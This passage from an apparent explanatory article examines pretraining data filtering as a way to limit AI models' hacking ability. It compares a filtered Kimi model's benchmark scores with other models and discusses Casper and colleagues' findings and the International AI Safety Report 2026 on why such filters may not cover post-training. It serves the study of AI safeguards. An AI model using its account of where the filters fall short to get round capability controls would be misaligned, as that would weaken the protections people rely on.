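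Even so, the conclusion depends heavily on the baseline and the measure. The filter lowered the score by 9.5 points, or about a tenth, but it doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The filtered model still did better than its predecessor. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* lists scores on the same test for two other Chinese models, 85.7 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 57.1 for GLM-5.3. The filtered Kimi looks slightly restrained beside DeepSeek's model but like a strong hacking model beside GLM-5.3. Only the comparison with its own unfiltered version shows the filter's effect, though an attacker choosing between models would care more about the other comparisons.

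### Broad subjects and narrow behaviours

If Casper and colleagues are right that filters last best when they cover a whole scientific field, developers have to weigh that durability against the loss of useful knowledge, which broad filters are most likely to damage. Casper and colleagues also say that the details of a filter seem to matter. They cite OpenAI's gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective, although OpenAI published no matched unfiltered model to compare it with. They complain that model documentation often omits how much data the developer removed, and they consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

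The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose writing group also included Casper, finds that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as further training for specific tasks and more computing power while the model answers. Pretraining still matters, and the report notes that larger initial training runs continue to improve models. But a filter that covers only pretraining leaves out a growing part of what makes a model capable, as Moonshot's reinforcement-learning tasks show. Comparing matched pairs as base models can't measure that part. For a pair to represent a frontier system, the same filter would have to cover the later training data, and both models would have to be tested on the same long tasks with tools.
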